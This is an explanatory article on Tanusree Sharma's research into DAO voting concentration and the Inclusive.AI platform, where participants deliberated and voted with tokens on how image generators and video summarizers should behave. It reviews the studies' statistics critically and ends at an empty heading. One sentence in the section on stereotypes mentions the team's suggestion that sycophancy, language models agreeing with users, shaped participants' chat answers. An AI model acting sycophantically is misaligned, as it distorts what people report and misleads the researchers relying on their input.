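# Tanusree Sharma and Inclusive.AI: public voting on how AI should behave

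## Who is Tanusree Sharma, and what did they learn from studying DAOs?

Tanusree Sharma is an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University who works on usable security, the design of security and privacy tools that ordinary people can manage. With colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, Sharma built Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a disputed AI behavior and then vote on how to change it. OpenAI funded the work through a 2023 grant program. The voting rules come from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online organizations whose members vote on proposals under rules written partly in blockchain software. Sharma had already studied how DAOs run in practice and found that a few large token holders dominated many of them.

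Sharma earned a bachelor's degree in information technology at Jahangirnagar University in Dhaka and began a PhD in informatics at Illinois in 2019, advised by Yang Wang. Several projects from those years concern people whom security tools serve poorly, especially blind people. Sharma lists publications on a dataset of images showing private information, which the team collected with blind people, and on a crypto wallet that the team redesigned over several rounds for blind users. A crypto wallet holds the secret keys that control a person's digital money. Sharma also studied how people choose and secure their wallets and how programmers look for security flaws in blockchain software.

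Sharma finished the PhD in July 2024. In a CV, Sharma (2024) describes the OpenAI grant as an award for the dissertation, *Engaging People in Ethical AI Development: Design, Dataset Creation, and Decision-Making*, so Inclusive.AI began as doctoral research. Sharma also won the John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Research Award that year and started at Penn State in August. Sharma runs a lab there that works on AI governance, privacy, deepfakes and personhood credentials, which let people prove online that they are human. By September 2025, Sharma (2025) was advising three doctoral students and had a Google grant to design tools that help blind and low-vision people deal with deepfakes.

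### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it, and no single operator can rewrite it. Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, can also store programs called smart contracts, which carry out set rules automatically. A smart contract can, for example, hold money and release it only when certain conditions are met. A DAO puts some of an organization's rules into smart contracts and leaves other decisions to a vote.

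Votes usually depend on governance tokens, digital units that give holders voting power. Founders and investors typically receive some tokens at the start, users can earn others, and in many DAOs anyone can buy more on an exchange. In *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of research on DAOs, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence. A member proposes a change, such as a new fee for a service the DAO controls. Token holders vote for or against it, normally with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, the new fee goes into the smart contract.

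Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, is one example of how a DAO's proposal rules can work. In the version examined in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), a proposer needed 25,000 of Compound's tokens, called COMP. Someone with fewer tokens could make a proposal only if other people delegated enough voting power to them. The proposal then needed 400,000 COMP to reach its quorum. If it passed, the software put it into effect after a 48-hour delay.

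Compound's members vote on-chain, meaning each vote is a blockchain transaction. A smart contract counts the votes and can carry out the result automatically, but voters pay a transaction fee. Other DAOs vote off-chain, mostly on a website called Snapshot, where voting is free and simpler. People then have to carry out the decision, commonly a small committee, and the software doesn't force them to follow the vote. The committee uses a multisig wallet, a joint account from which money moves only when enough members sign, for example four out of seven.

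### Ten DAOs up close

Sharma's first DAO study examined whether these organizations are in fact decentralized and autonomous, as their name claims. The 2023 preprint is the fuller version; Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) published a shorter one at the IEEE International Conference on Blockchain and Cryptocurrency. The team picked ten DAOs started between 2019 and 2022, including an investment fund with $1.6 billion, a sports community and a campaign for Julian Assange. They collected the proposals, votes and contract code. They also interviewed eight people who worked in or around DAOs and held two group sessions with other experts, partly to learn which measurements practitioners would find meaningful.

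The practitioners were blunt about "whales", the members with very large holdings. One asked whether anybody could call a DAO decentralized when three or four holders out of 10,000 had 51% of the power. Another said proposal authors chased whales for support because proposals often missed their quorum without them. A third said many small holders never read the proposals and followed the whales' early votes. The same person had avoided voting against a proposal for fear of losing reputation.

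To put numbers on this, Sharma and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income and wealth. It compares every voter's holding with every other voter's. For n voters with holdings x₁ to xₙ,

Gini = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

Suppose there are five voters, one with 16 tokens and four with 1 token each. One voter then owns four fifths of the tokens. Only the four pairs that include this voter differ, each by 15 tokens. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 4 × 15 = 120. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 20 = 200, so the Gini coefficient is 0.6. It would be 0 if everyone held the same amount, and close to 1 if one voter out of many owned everything.

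The team added the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who could together control the outcome, and entropy, which rises when power is spread over more people. They also calculated a second Gini coefficient after multiplying each voter's tokens by the number of proposals that person voted on, since tokens that never vote decide nothing. Results for six of the ten DAOs:

| DAO | Voters | Gini, tokens | Gini, tokens × participation | Nakamoto coefficient |
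|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 2,483 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 15 |
| Krausehouse | 592 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 7 |
| AssangeDAO | 1,066 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Bankless DAO | 3,234 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 268 |
| Proof of Humanity | 3,086 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1,448 |
| Meta Gamma Delta | 19 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9 |

Fifteen addresses could control a vote at Compound, and seven could at Krausehouse, the sports community. These figures cover only addresses that voted. Compound had about 206,000 token holders, who cast 12,750 votes on 137 proposals, or roughly 93 per proposal.

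Wealthier proposers were also more likely to get their proposals passed. At Compound, companies and well-known individuals largely set the agenda, writing 101 of 128 proposals, and they succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for small holders. Larger holdings also predicted success at Krausehouse and at dxDAO, a DAO that funds software. This alone does not prove that wealth caused the success, since professional teams may simply write better proposals.

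Proof of Humanity gives each member one vote, with some extra weight for those who receive delegations. Its token Gini is close to zero, and it would take nearly half of the voters to control an outcome. But members still had unequal influence. The Gini rises to 0.73 when participation is included, because some members voted on many proposals and most voted on few.

Sharma and colleagues also report that decentralization improved over time in the two DAOs with one vote per person, while it got worse in several that tied votes to tokens. The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Proof of Humanity improved only in entropy, which can rise just because more people join, and its Gini coefficient went up slightly over the same period. The other DAO, Meta Gamma Delta, had 19 voters. The team warned against concluding that one person, one vote is always the better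 rule.

Autonomy was harder to define because some interviewees took it to mean software doing the work in place of people, while others took it to mean freedom from outside influence. The team therefore checked whether a contract could carry out any kind of decision by itself, how many proposals depended on outsiders after the vote, and whether proposals that passed took effect. Compound could run the whole process on-chain, and only 16% of its proposals relied on third parties, yet the abstract groups it with the more dependent DAOs, which does not fit that figure. At Krausehouse the share was 75%, mostly because members voted to pay people for future work. Fourteen of the 113 proposals that passed there never took effect, and the team could not establish the status of another 44.

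The team mainly advised DAOs to separate voting power from money. A DAO could issue tokens that nobody can sell, award votes for contributions, or give each person one vote. Where tokens remain tradable, the team suggested quadratic voting, in which each additional vote requires more tokens than the last.

### A hundred DAOs

Ten DAOs are too few to show which kinds tend toward concentration, so for *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 from a catalog of 2,391. They grouped the catalog by type of DAO, treasury size, voting system and whether the token had monetary value, then sampled at random from each group in proportion to its size.

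The general pattern matched the earlier one. The 91 DAOs in the results table had an average Gini coefficient of 0.79, and in about half of them, nine or fewer voters could control a decision. But the scores varied widely. Aave, a lending service, scored 0.999, while CityDAO, a social DAO, scored 0.25 and would take 1,046 voters to control. The team thinks CityDAO's use of quadratic voting may have helped, but a single case isn't enough to establish that.

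Tradable tokens were the factor most clearly associated with concentrated voting power. DAOs whose tokens could be traded had significantly higher Gini coefficients than the others, both on average over time (t ≈ 5.05) and at the latest count (t ≈ 3.47), with p-values below 0.001. Entropy and the Nakamoto coefficient did not differ consistently between the groups. Only about 15% of the sample had tokens with no market value, so the comparison rests on a small group, and those DAOs also differed from the rest in other ways.

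Gini coefficients also varied by type of DAO. They were lower for research, social and sports DAOs than for investment and infrastructure DAOs. Power became more concentrated over time in financial DAOs such as SushiSwap and Lido, and less concentrated in CityDAO and LexDAO. Gitcoin DAO and Curve were exceptions. Power became more concentrated in Gitcoin DAO, which funds public projects, and slightly less concentrated in Curve, a financial DAO.

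The regressions, which were meant to separate these factors, are less trustworthy. Sharma and colleagues call the effect of a token market on the average Gini coefficient significant but report a p-value of 0.807. They call the effect on the latest Gini coefficient insignificant but report a p-value below 0.001. They probably swapped the two p-values. A coefficient of 1.15 for social DAOs is implausible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and its positive sign contradicts the claim that social DAOs are less concentrated. The finding that DAOs with less variance in voting power are more decentralized is close to true by definition. The simple comparison between tradable and non-tradable tokens is still useful as evidence of a correlation.

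### Outside evidence, and a puzzle

Researchers with no tie to Sharma have found similar concentration. In March 2026 the European Central Bank published a working paper on four financial protocols (Aave, MakerDAO, Ampleforth and Uniswap). According to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, the 100 largest holders owned more than 80% of the tokens in each, and the top five owned about half at Aave and Uniswap. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sharma's, because she counted voters rather than all token holders, and some of the large holders are exchanges that keep tokens for customers. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), an analysis from Sharma's circle, found that even after small holders had delegated their voting power, its Gini coefficient was above 0.94 at Compound, Uniswap, Aave and ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain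 addresses.

Balietti and colleagues describe one consequence of this concentration. In mid-2024, a large holder known as Humpy gathered enough COMP to pass a proposal that would send part of Compound's reserves to a vault that Humpy controlled. Many members regarded it as an attack, although it went through the DAO's normal voting procedure.

*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó and colleagues, 2025) complicates Sharma's remedy, because taking away the market for voting power was not enough to keep power spread out. The study examined all 92 DAOs on a platform where voting power took the form of reputation that members could not sell, which the designers had hoped would stop wealth from turning into control. Yet the larger DAOs tended to be more unequal. At dxDAO, which is also in Sharma's sample of ten, 16 of 489 members held a majority, and the Gini coefficient was 0.90. (Sharma's team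 had put it at 0.99, with one voter in control, which looks too extreme beside this fuller count.) There were counterexamples, such as Genesis Alpha, which had 268 members and a Gini coefficient of only 0.38.

Sharma nevertheless chose DAO methods for AI. In August 2023, a few months after the ten-DAO preprint, they gave a talk at Stanford on using DAO tools outside DAOs, with democratic input to AI as the example. In the later paper on 100 DAOs, Sharma and colleagues argue that the technology could make public participation in AI decisions transparent and give minorities a voice.

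The choice makes more sense if the problem is how tokens are distributed. A research team that runs a vote on AI can hand out the tokens itself and forbid their sale, so nobody can buy up a large share. But the team must then decide how many tokens each person receives and how tokens turn into votes, which gives the organizers power too. An equal start also wouldn't guarantee equal influence later. At Proof of Humanity, members began with almost the same voting power, but those who kept participating still had far more influence.

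## How does Inclusive.AI work, and why did OpenAI pay for it?

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI argued in its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), that no single person, company or country should dictate these rules. It wanted processes in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide by a transparent method.

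OpenAI limited the program to questions about how models behave, because it could then test a changed model against the old one. It suggested eight questions, including whether AI assistants should give medical advice and how far they should adapt to a user's tastes. The Inclusive.AI team took up OpenAI's question about how an image generator should balance varied and similar results when someone asks for "a CEO" or "a nurse" without adding detail.

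OpenAI cared more about the methods than the answers, and said that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 people, release its code and publish a report by October 20, about three months after the planned selection date. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that OpenAI also hoped to avoid the pitfalls that social media companies had run into.

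Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of employees and outside experts chose ten with different backgrounds and approaches. Inclusive.AI suited at least two of the published criteria. OpenAI wanted small groups to have influence over matters that concern them, and it wanted processes that could run online with many people.

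In their interim report to OpenAI, *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues give an example of why this was needed. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, had added an AI service that describes photographs. They say the service stopped describing people in pictures, and that blind users, whom nobody had consulted, protested. They argue that a vote among those users could have shown developers both what people wanted and how much it mattered to them.

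### The team, and Sharma's part in it

Yang Wang, Sharma's doctoral adviser, and Yun Huang headed the project at Illinois. Dawn Song and Yujin Kwon (who later published as Yujin Potter) joined from Berkeley, and Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock joined from Stanford. Jongwon Park and Yiren Liu, also from Illinois, are co-authors of the interim report.

Sharma is the first author of that report and of the two later papers on the platform, and the grant formed part of their dissertation. In *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development* (2023), a news story about the award, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences describes Wang and Huang as "spearheading" the work and adds that Sharma was also leading it. A later funding application, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI*, credits Sharma with leading the development of the first version.

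OpenAI's part is easy to overstate. Penn State's story, *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, mentions collaborators from OpenAI. But the journal paper it covers, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), lists nine authors, none with an OpenAI affiliation. OpenAI did offer all ten teams support and guidance, which may be what Penn State meant.

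The finished project was smaller than the plan. The University of Illinois, which put the grant at $110,000, had announced that the team would build a ChatGPT plugin and work with a wider range of groups, including teenagers, older people and people of color. The team instead built a website, and its first experiment involved blind people in the US and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The journal paper covers 177 participants, and the university's project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, lists 235 users. Both figures are less than half of the 500 OpenAI had asked for.

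### From sign-up to vote

A participant in the first experiment signs up with an email address, and Web3Auth, an outside login service, creates a crypto wallet for them. The wallet's secret key is split among several parties, so the participant doesn't have to look after it. They also don't need to own any cryptocurrency. The research team's smart contract adds voting tokens to the wallet. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) specify in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, a paper on the second experiment, that the contracts run on Optimism, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

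The participant then chats with an AI. The chat begins with images that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". The concern is that such a model tends to draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. The participant chooses "yes", "no" or "maybe" to say whether they would want the scene presented differently. The AI then asks follow-up questions to find out what they mean and what they would expect from an image generator.

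The participant then moves to a forum to discuss the same issue. Each of the four experimental groups has its own forum, so participants talk only with those who will vote under the same rules. If nobody knows how to begin, the site suggests topics that the team drew from a pilot with 56 people in the US and the Global South. Participants can also ask an AI to explain the voting method. No human or AI moderator guides the discussion, and Sharma and colleagues list the fixed instructions as one of the study's weaknesses.

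Finally, the participant opens a proposal titled "Update Current AI Model", divides their tokens among four options and casts the vote. In the version Sharma and colleagues describe for the second experiment, clicking "Cast Vote" makes Web3Auth sign a message with the participant's key and send it to Snapshot, a voting service that many DAOs use. The signature shows that the wallet's holder cast the vote and that nobody has altered it. Each experimental group has a separate "space" on Snapshot, where the team sets who may make proposals, who may vote and how the votes count.

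The team gives two incompatible accounts of where these votes are stored. In the journal paper, they write that the platform records votes and proposals on-chain and leaves only the discussion off-chain, but in the interim report they present Snapshot as a tool for off-chain governance. The interim report is probably right about the votes, because a Snapshot vote is a signed message, not a blockchain transaction, and none of the three papers describes copying the votes to a blockchain later. The tokens are on-chain, so an outsider could check how many each wallet received.

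The vote tally goes to the researchers, and any change to DALL·E would have depended on OpenAI. At Compound, by contrast, a successful proposal takes effect automatically.

### Who writes the options

In the first experiment, participants could vote to keep the current model, have it use additional information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests. Sharma and colleagues say these options came from participants' chats and group discussions. But the team let only "AI actors", meaning the side that builds the models, put proposals on the ballot, and left proposals from participants for future work.

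Sharma and colleagues explain more fully how they drafted the options for the second experiment, which concerned AI summaries of a political video. They took the initial options from the research literature. Few voters would have understood two of these, "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". After a pilot, the team replaced them with two plainer choices, providing more specific facts and analyzing the speakers' emotions and sentiment. They retained the options of a user feedback loop and the current model.

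The pilot improved the ballot, but the researchers decided which of the participants' ideas became options, and that choice can matter as much as the voting rule. Two of the four options on the image ballot involved tailoring pictures to the individual user, and none was simply to show more varied pictures by default. A participant who wanted that had to pick the closest option, even though OpenAI had originally asked about the balance between varied and uniform images.

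### Weighted and quadratic voting

The experiments compared two ways of counting. In both, a voter can put all their tokens on one option or spread them over several. If voter i puts xᵢⱼ tokens on option j, then

weighted votes for option j = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

quadratic votes for option j = Σᵢ √xᵢⱼ.

Four tokens on an option are therefore worth four votes under weighted voting and two under quadratic voting, to use the team's own example. The papers often call the weighted condition "ranked". At the program's demo day, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team explained that it used weighted voting as a stand-in for ranked-choice voting. In a ranked-choice election, unlike on Inclusive.AI, people put candidates in order, and officials usually eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer those votes, round by round.

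The case for the square root is clearest when some people hold far more tokens than others. Suppose ten voters share 100 tokens. Two of them hold 40 each and back one option, while the other eight hold 2.5 each and back another.

| Rule | Votes from the two large holders | Votes from the eight small holders | Large holders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Quadratic | 2 × √40 ≈ 12.65 | 8 × √2.5 ≈ 12.65 | 50% |
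| One person, one vote | 2 | 8 | 20% |

Under weighted voting, the two large holders decide the outcome. Quadratic voting produces a tie, because a person with 16 times as many tokens gets only four times as many votes. This is a big improvement for the eight small holders, although the two large holders together still have as many votes as all eight.

Sharma and colleagues' second reason for quadratic voting is that it gives minorities more influence on the issues they care about most. This reason doesn't follow from the first. Someone with few tokens and someone with an unpopular but strong opinion may both belong to a minority, but the square root affects them differently.

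Suppose everyone has 100 tokens. Under quadratic voting, a voter who puts all of them on one option gives it 10 votes, while a voter who puts 25 on each of four options gives each one 5 votes. The first voter puts four times as many tokens on a single option as the second but gives it only twice as many votes. Under weighted voting, it would get four times as many. Quadratic voting therefore gives strong preferences less weight than weighted voting does, but more than one person, one vote, which counts every ballot equally.

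The difference can change which option wins. For example, ten voters might each have 100 tokens. Three care only about option A and put everything on it. The other seven have milder views and each put 40 tokens on B, 30 on C and 30 on D. Weighted voting gives A 300 votes, B 280, and C and D 210 each, so the minority's option wins. Quadratic voting gives A 30 votes, B about 44, and C and D about 38 each, so B wins and A comes last.

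Voters also lose little by spreading their tokens under the quadratic rule. If a voter moves one of 100 tokens from a favorite to a second choice, the favorite loses about 0.05 votes and the second choice gains a whole vote. People who find several options acceptable can therefore cast more votes in total (up to 20 over four options) than people who insist on one.

Voters in every condition could distribute their tokens, but strong feelings had more effect under the weighted rule. OpenAI missed this distinction in its January 2024 update on the project. It noted that Inclusive.AI recorded how strongly people felt by letting them distribute tokens, then summarized the team's finding as a preference for methods that show strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team, which would build a system for public input and run pilots with the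 grant teams' prototypes.

The idea that quadratic voting protects passionate minorities comes from a different setting. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl, whom Sharma and colleagues cite for the method, proposed giving voters a budget of credits to spend across many separate issues. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two votes cost 4, and ten cost 100, so each extra vote costs more than the one before. The fifth vote costs 9 credits, for example, and the tenth costs 19. A sensible voter stops buying votes on an issue when the next one is worth less to them than spending the same credits on another issue. The number of votes people buy then reflects how much they care, and a minority can win on the issue that matters most to it by giving up influence on others.

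Inclusive.AI held only one vote, on one question, so participants had no reason to save tokens for a later issue. Someone who mildly preferred an option and someone whose daily life depended on it could each spend 100 tokens to give it 10 votes. The platform could come closer to the original scheme if the same people voted on a series of questions and carried unspent tokens from one to the next.

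### Why a fifth of the voters got most of the tokens

Each of the two voting rules was tested under two distributions of tokens: an equal-power condition, in which everyone received the same number, and a 20/80 condition, in which 20% of participants received 80% of the tokens. The website randomly assigned people to the four resulting groups. At the demo day, the team said that adding other voting methods would have raised the number of groups to 16, too many for the time available.

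The team designed the 20/80 condition partly to imitate real organizations. They labeled the favored fifth "early adopters" because people who join a DAO at the start often end up with much of its voting power. In the 100 DAOs that Sharma studied, though, voting power was on average more concentrated than in this condition.

At the demo day, the team also presented unequal tokens as serving a nearly opposite purpose, which was to give more of a voice to underserved groups, who are usually outnumbered when everyone has the same power. In the journal paper, Sharma and colleagues apply this to AI tools for people with visual impairments, who might deserve more votes than others on questions about those tools because the tools affect them most.

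The first experiment could not test that second idea. One round included only people from the Global South and the other only blind people in the US, so the extra tokens gave some members of an underserved group more voting power than others in the same group. To test whether extra votes protect blind users, the team would have had to put blind and sighted people in the same vote and give the blind participants the larger share of tokens.

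## What did the two experiments find?

Most participants in both experiments rated the process highly, and equal voting power made them less worried that the vote would have unexpected results. The evidence that the voting method changed what people chose is much weaker. In the first experiment, on stereotypes in AI images, quadratic voting may have reduced support for one option among participants from the Global South. In the second, on AI summaries of a political debate, people made much the same choices under both methods.

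### Two rounds of voting on AI images

In their March 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Sharma and colleagues report on 177 participants, 102 from the Global South in the first round and 75 blind people in the US in the second. They randomly assigned participants to the four voting conditions, with 24 to 27 people in each condition in the first round and 18 to 20 in the second.

The team recruited participants through its own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages, and accepted only people who already used generative AI. More than three quarters were under 35, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and about half used tools like ChatGPT almost every day. The votes therefore can't show what blind Americans or people in the Global South want in general. But the team assigned participants to conditions at random, so it could still test whether people in different conditions voted differently.

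The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that participants gave to each option.

| Round and condition | Keep the current model | Use additional user information | Track and apply user preferences | Add flags or tags to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South: quadratic, equal | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South: quadratic, 20/80 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Global South: weighted, equal | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
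| Global South: weighted, 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Blind US users: quadratic, equal | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Blind US users: quadratic, 20/80 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind US users: weighted, equal | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind US users: weighted, 20/80 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

Few people wanted to keep the model as it was. Tracking and applying user preferences had the highest average share in all four Global South conditions. Among blind US users, adding flags or tags came first in three conditions and tracking preferences in the fourth.

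These averages, which are not vote counts, give every participant the same weight, whereas a favored voter in a 20/80 condition had 16 times as many tokens as the others. Sharma and colleagues say in the interim report that different voting arrangements produced different winners, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

### Did the voting rules change the choices?

To find out, the team used multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which tests whether groups differ across several measurements considered together. Here, the measurements were the shares each person gave to the four options. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the voting rule had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

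Voting method was significantly associated with people's choices in the Global South round (p = 0.022) but not among blind US users (p = 0.37). The difference in the Global South round was mostly in support for using additional information about the user, which received about 27% of people's tokens under weighted voting and 15% under quadratic voting. Quadratic voting's square root doesn't obviously explain why people would support this option in particular less.

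Unspent tokens may be part of the reason. The four shares should add up to 100%, but in the Global South round they add up to about 93% under weighted voting and 87% under quadratic voting, probably because some people left tokens unspent or didn't vote. So about half of the drop in support for using additional information matches a rise in missing tokens rather than a rise in support for other options.

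The separate forums are another possible cause, because one persuasive comment could have shifted a whole group. MANOVA treats the participants as independent and can't separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of a voting rule.

The association in the Global South round was no longer significant (p = 0.11) after the team added an interaction, a term that lets the effect of the voting method vary with the distribution of tokens. This weakens the result less than it seems to, because the team coded each condition as 0 or 1, so the p-value for voting method in the larger model probably reflects only the 20/80 groups, about half the sample. The interaction was negligible (p = 0.93), so the simpler model is more informative.

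Whether voting power was equal or unequal made no significant difference to choices in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40). With the interaction included, the p-value for blind US users fell to 0.08. Sharma and colleagues call this significant, although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They point to the two weighted-voting groups, where adding flags or tags received 41% under equal power and 22% under 20/80 power. That gap is large, but each group had only 18 people, and groups that small can differ a lot by chance.

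### What people said about stereotypes

The discussions reveal more about what participants wanted than the vote does. Neither group rejected stereotypes outright. Many participants from the Global South said the AI's picture was accurate because almost all the nurses they saw were women, and one argued that a user who wanted something else could ask for it. A US participant made a similar argument, saying that 86% of nurses are women. A few people thought representation mattered more than statistical accuracy.

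The groups differed more over errors. Global South participants tended to accept a "middle ground", with some variety but not so much that it would confuse people. US participants wanted the AI to be either fully accurate or open about its inaccuracies. Some people in the Global South also judged whether the scene was socially appropriate, and one found it odd that the nurse stood so close to the CEO. The team found no similar comments from US participants.

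Sharma and colleagues found that US participants were less tolerant of inaccurate output, and the US participant they quote on nurses defended the stereotypical picture of a female nurse as the default. This evidence doesn't support the claim in their discussion that US participants were less tolerant of images that show nurses as women.

Both groups wanted the AI to offer several images for a vague prompt so that users could choose, but the ballot didn't include this option. Some participants worried that tailoring images to each user would invade privacy or narrow exposure to other cultures. Still, tracking user preferences was the leading option in the Global South round.

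People's comments to the AI were also more scattered than their group discussions, which had more considered answers and more disagreement. The team suggests that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, may help explain the difference.

### How democratic did the process feel?

Participants liked the process. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.23 on average for being enjoyable or meaningful, and 6.14 for whether the team would use their contributions appropriately. Trust that the process would reflect public consensus on bias was a little lower, at 5.80. Sharma and colleagues present these as the views of 177 people, but the percentages and averages fit only 138 respondents. If the other 39 skipped the questions because they were less interested, the scores are too favorable. The $40 payment for about an hour's work may also have encouraged generous answers.

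The team then compared ratings between conditions. Some questions were directly about the vote, such as whether it was fair or decisive. The team adapted others, the V-Dem measures, from Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates how democratic countries are. Some of these measures fit a website vote poorly. For example, one concerns judicial constraints on the executive, but Inclusive.AI has no court or executive.

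Quadratic voting had mixed results. Participants rated it 0.39 points fairer than weighted voting on a five-point scale (p = 0.037) and gave it a somewhat higher score for political equality (p = 0.058). But they gave it lower scores for participatory democracy (−0.22, p = 0.044) and civil liberties (−0.20, p = 0.022). The team chose quadratic voting partly to protect minorities, yet it also scored lower for liberal democracy (−0.21, p = 0.059), which in the V-Dem project covers individual and minority rights and limits on power.

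People found the voting method most meaningful for including their voice under quadratic voting with equal power. Quadratic voting's advantage on this question was 0.62 points larger under equal power than under 20/80 power (p = 0.003). This is surprising because the square root limits large holders most when holdings are unequal. One participant praised quadratic voting because "no one had special influence", which describes equal power better than it describes the square root.

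Equal power had clearer effects. People with equal power were much less likely to think the distribution of votes could lead to unexpected outcomes (−0.97, p < 0.001), and they rated the process higher on electoral democracy (0.28, p = 0.001).

Some other results are hard to interpret because the signs of the coefficients don't match the text. The team says equal power made the process seem more decisive and more orderly, but reports negative coefficients for both (−0.43 and −0.31). It also says quadratic voting seemed more orderly, but the coefficient is −0.33. The team may have scored these questions in reverse for the regressions. The paper links to a public data set, which could help an outsider check.

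The number of tests is also a problem. The team compared the survey's 23 ratings by both voting method and voting power, which makes 46 possible comparisons before any interactions. If neither factor had any effect, about two of the 46 would still have p-values below 0.05 on average. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold here to about 0.001. None of the results for quadratic voting on its own would meet that threshold, but the effects of equal power on ratings of unexpected outcomes and electoral democracy would.

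The ratings may also partly reflect how people already felt about AI. Participants who trusted AI more, particularly its fairness, tended to find the voting method more relevant (a correlation of 0.33). The interim report includes a grid of 414 such correlations. If none were real, about 21 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, but this one is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

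### The political-video experiment

Sharma and colleagues presented the second experiment at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2025. They chose a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They first interviewed ten US journalists and media specialists, who described how they would report on the clip and then assessed ChatGPT's summary of it. The experts found the summary accurate but flat. It left out the speakers' tone, the personal attacks and the background a reader would need.

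The team then recruited 114 US adults through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and paid them $30 each. About half were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. The participants discussed an AI summary of the clip and voted on how to improve such summaries. The table again shows average percentages of tokens.

| Condition | Keep the current model | Provide more specific facts | Integrate a user feedback loop | Analyze emotions and sentiment |
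|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Weighted, equal | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 |

More specific facts came first in every condition, and analysis of emotions came second. In the abstract, the team says that experts emphasized emotion and narrative while the public preferred facts and emotional neutrality. This overstates the contrast because the experts also stressed fact-checking, and many members of the public complained that the summary left out how heated the debate was.

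In an earlier draft with a fuller account, Sharma and colleagues report that participants also disagreed about whether the AI should check the candidates' claims. Some thought this was crucial, one wasn't looking for it in a video summary, and another warned that fact-checkers can be biased. Someone who voted for "more specific facts" could have wanted fact-checking or just more detail about what the candidates said.

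Sharma and colleagues also write in the abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". If "outcomes" means what people chose, the evidence suggests otherwise. They report no test of whether voting method affected choices, and they describe support for the two leading options as consistent across methods. With the equal and 20/80 groups combined, no option's average share differs by more than three percentage points between weighted and quadratic voting.

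The team argues that early adopters, who held most of the tokens, affected the result in the 20/80 conditions. The gap between emotional analysis and the feedback loop was smaller in those conditions, falling from about 11 to 9 points under quadratic voting and from 10 to 5 under weighted voting. But these figures come from averages that count every participant equally, so they can't show that early adopters were responsible.

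Differences between the parties were also uncertain. Republicans supported more specific facts less than Democrats did (p = 0.084) and supported a feedback loop more (p = 0.054). Neither result is significant by the usual standard, and only about 25 participants were Republicans. The team still treats the difference as a finding in its discussion.

The voting rules had more effect on how people felt about the process. Participants were more confident that the distribution of power would not produce unexpected outcomes if they had quadratic voting (0.48, p = 0.013) or equal power, where nobody had extra tokens (0.40, p = 0.038). The interaction was large (1.15, p = 0.002), which implies that nearly all the benefit of quadratic voting came from the equal-power group. Quadratic voting also reassured people most under equal power in the first experiment.

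Equal power also raised the score for political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). This result is strong but unsurprising, because the team had given these participants equal votes.

The two experiments found opposite effects of quadratic voting on people's sense of liberal democracy. The abstract of the video paper says that quadratic voting reinforced it, but the published text gives no figure. The draft reports an increase of 0.25 points (p = 0.036). In the image experiment, quadratic voting lowered the score by almost the same amount. The topics and participants differed, so both results could be real, but with so many comparisons, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Quadratic voting raised the score for political equality in both experiments (by 0.26 and 0.49 points).

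### Changing sample sizes and missing comparisons

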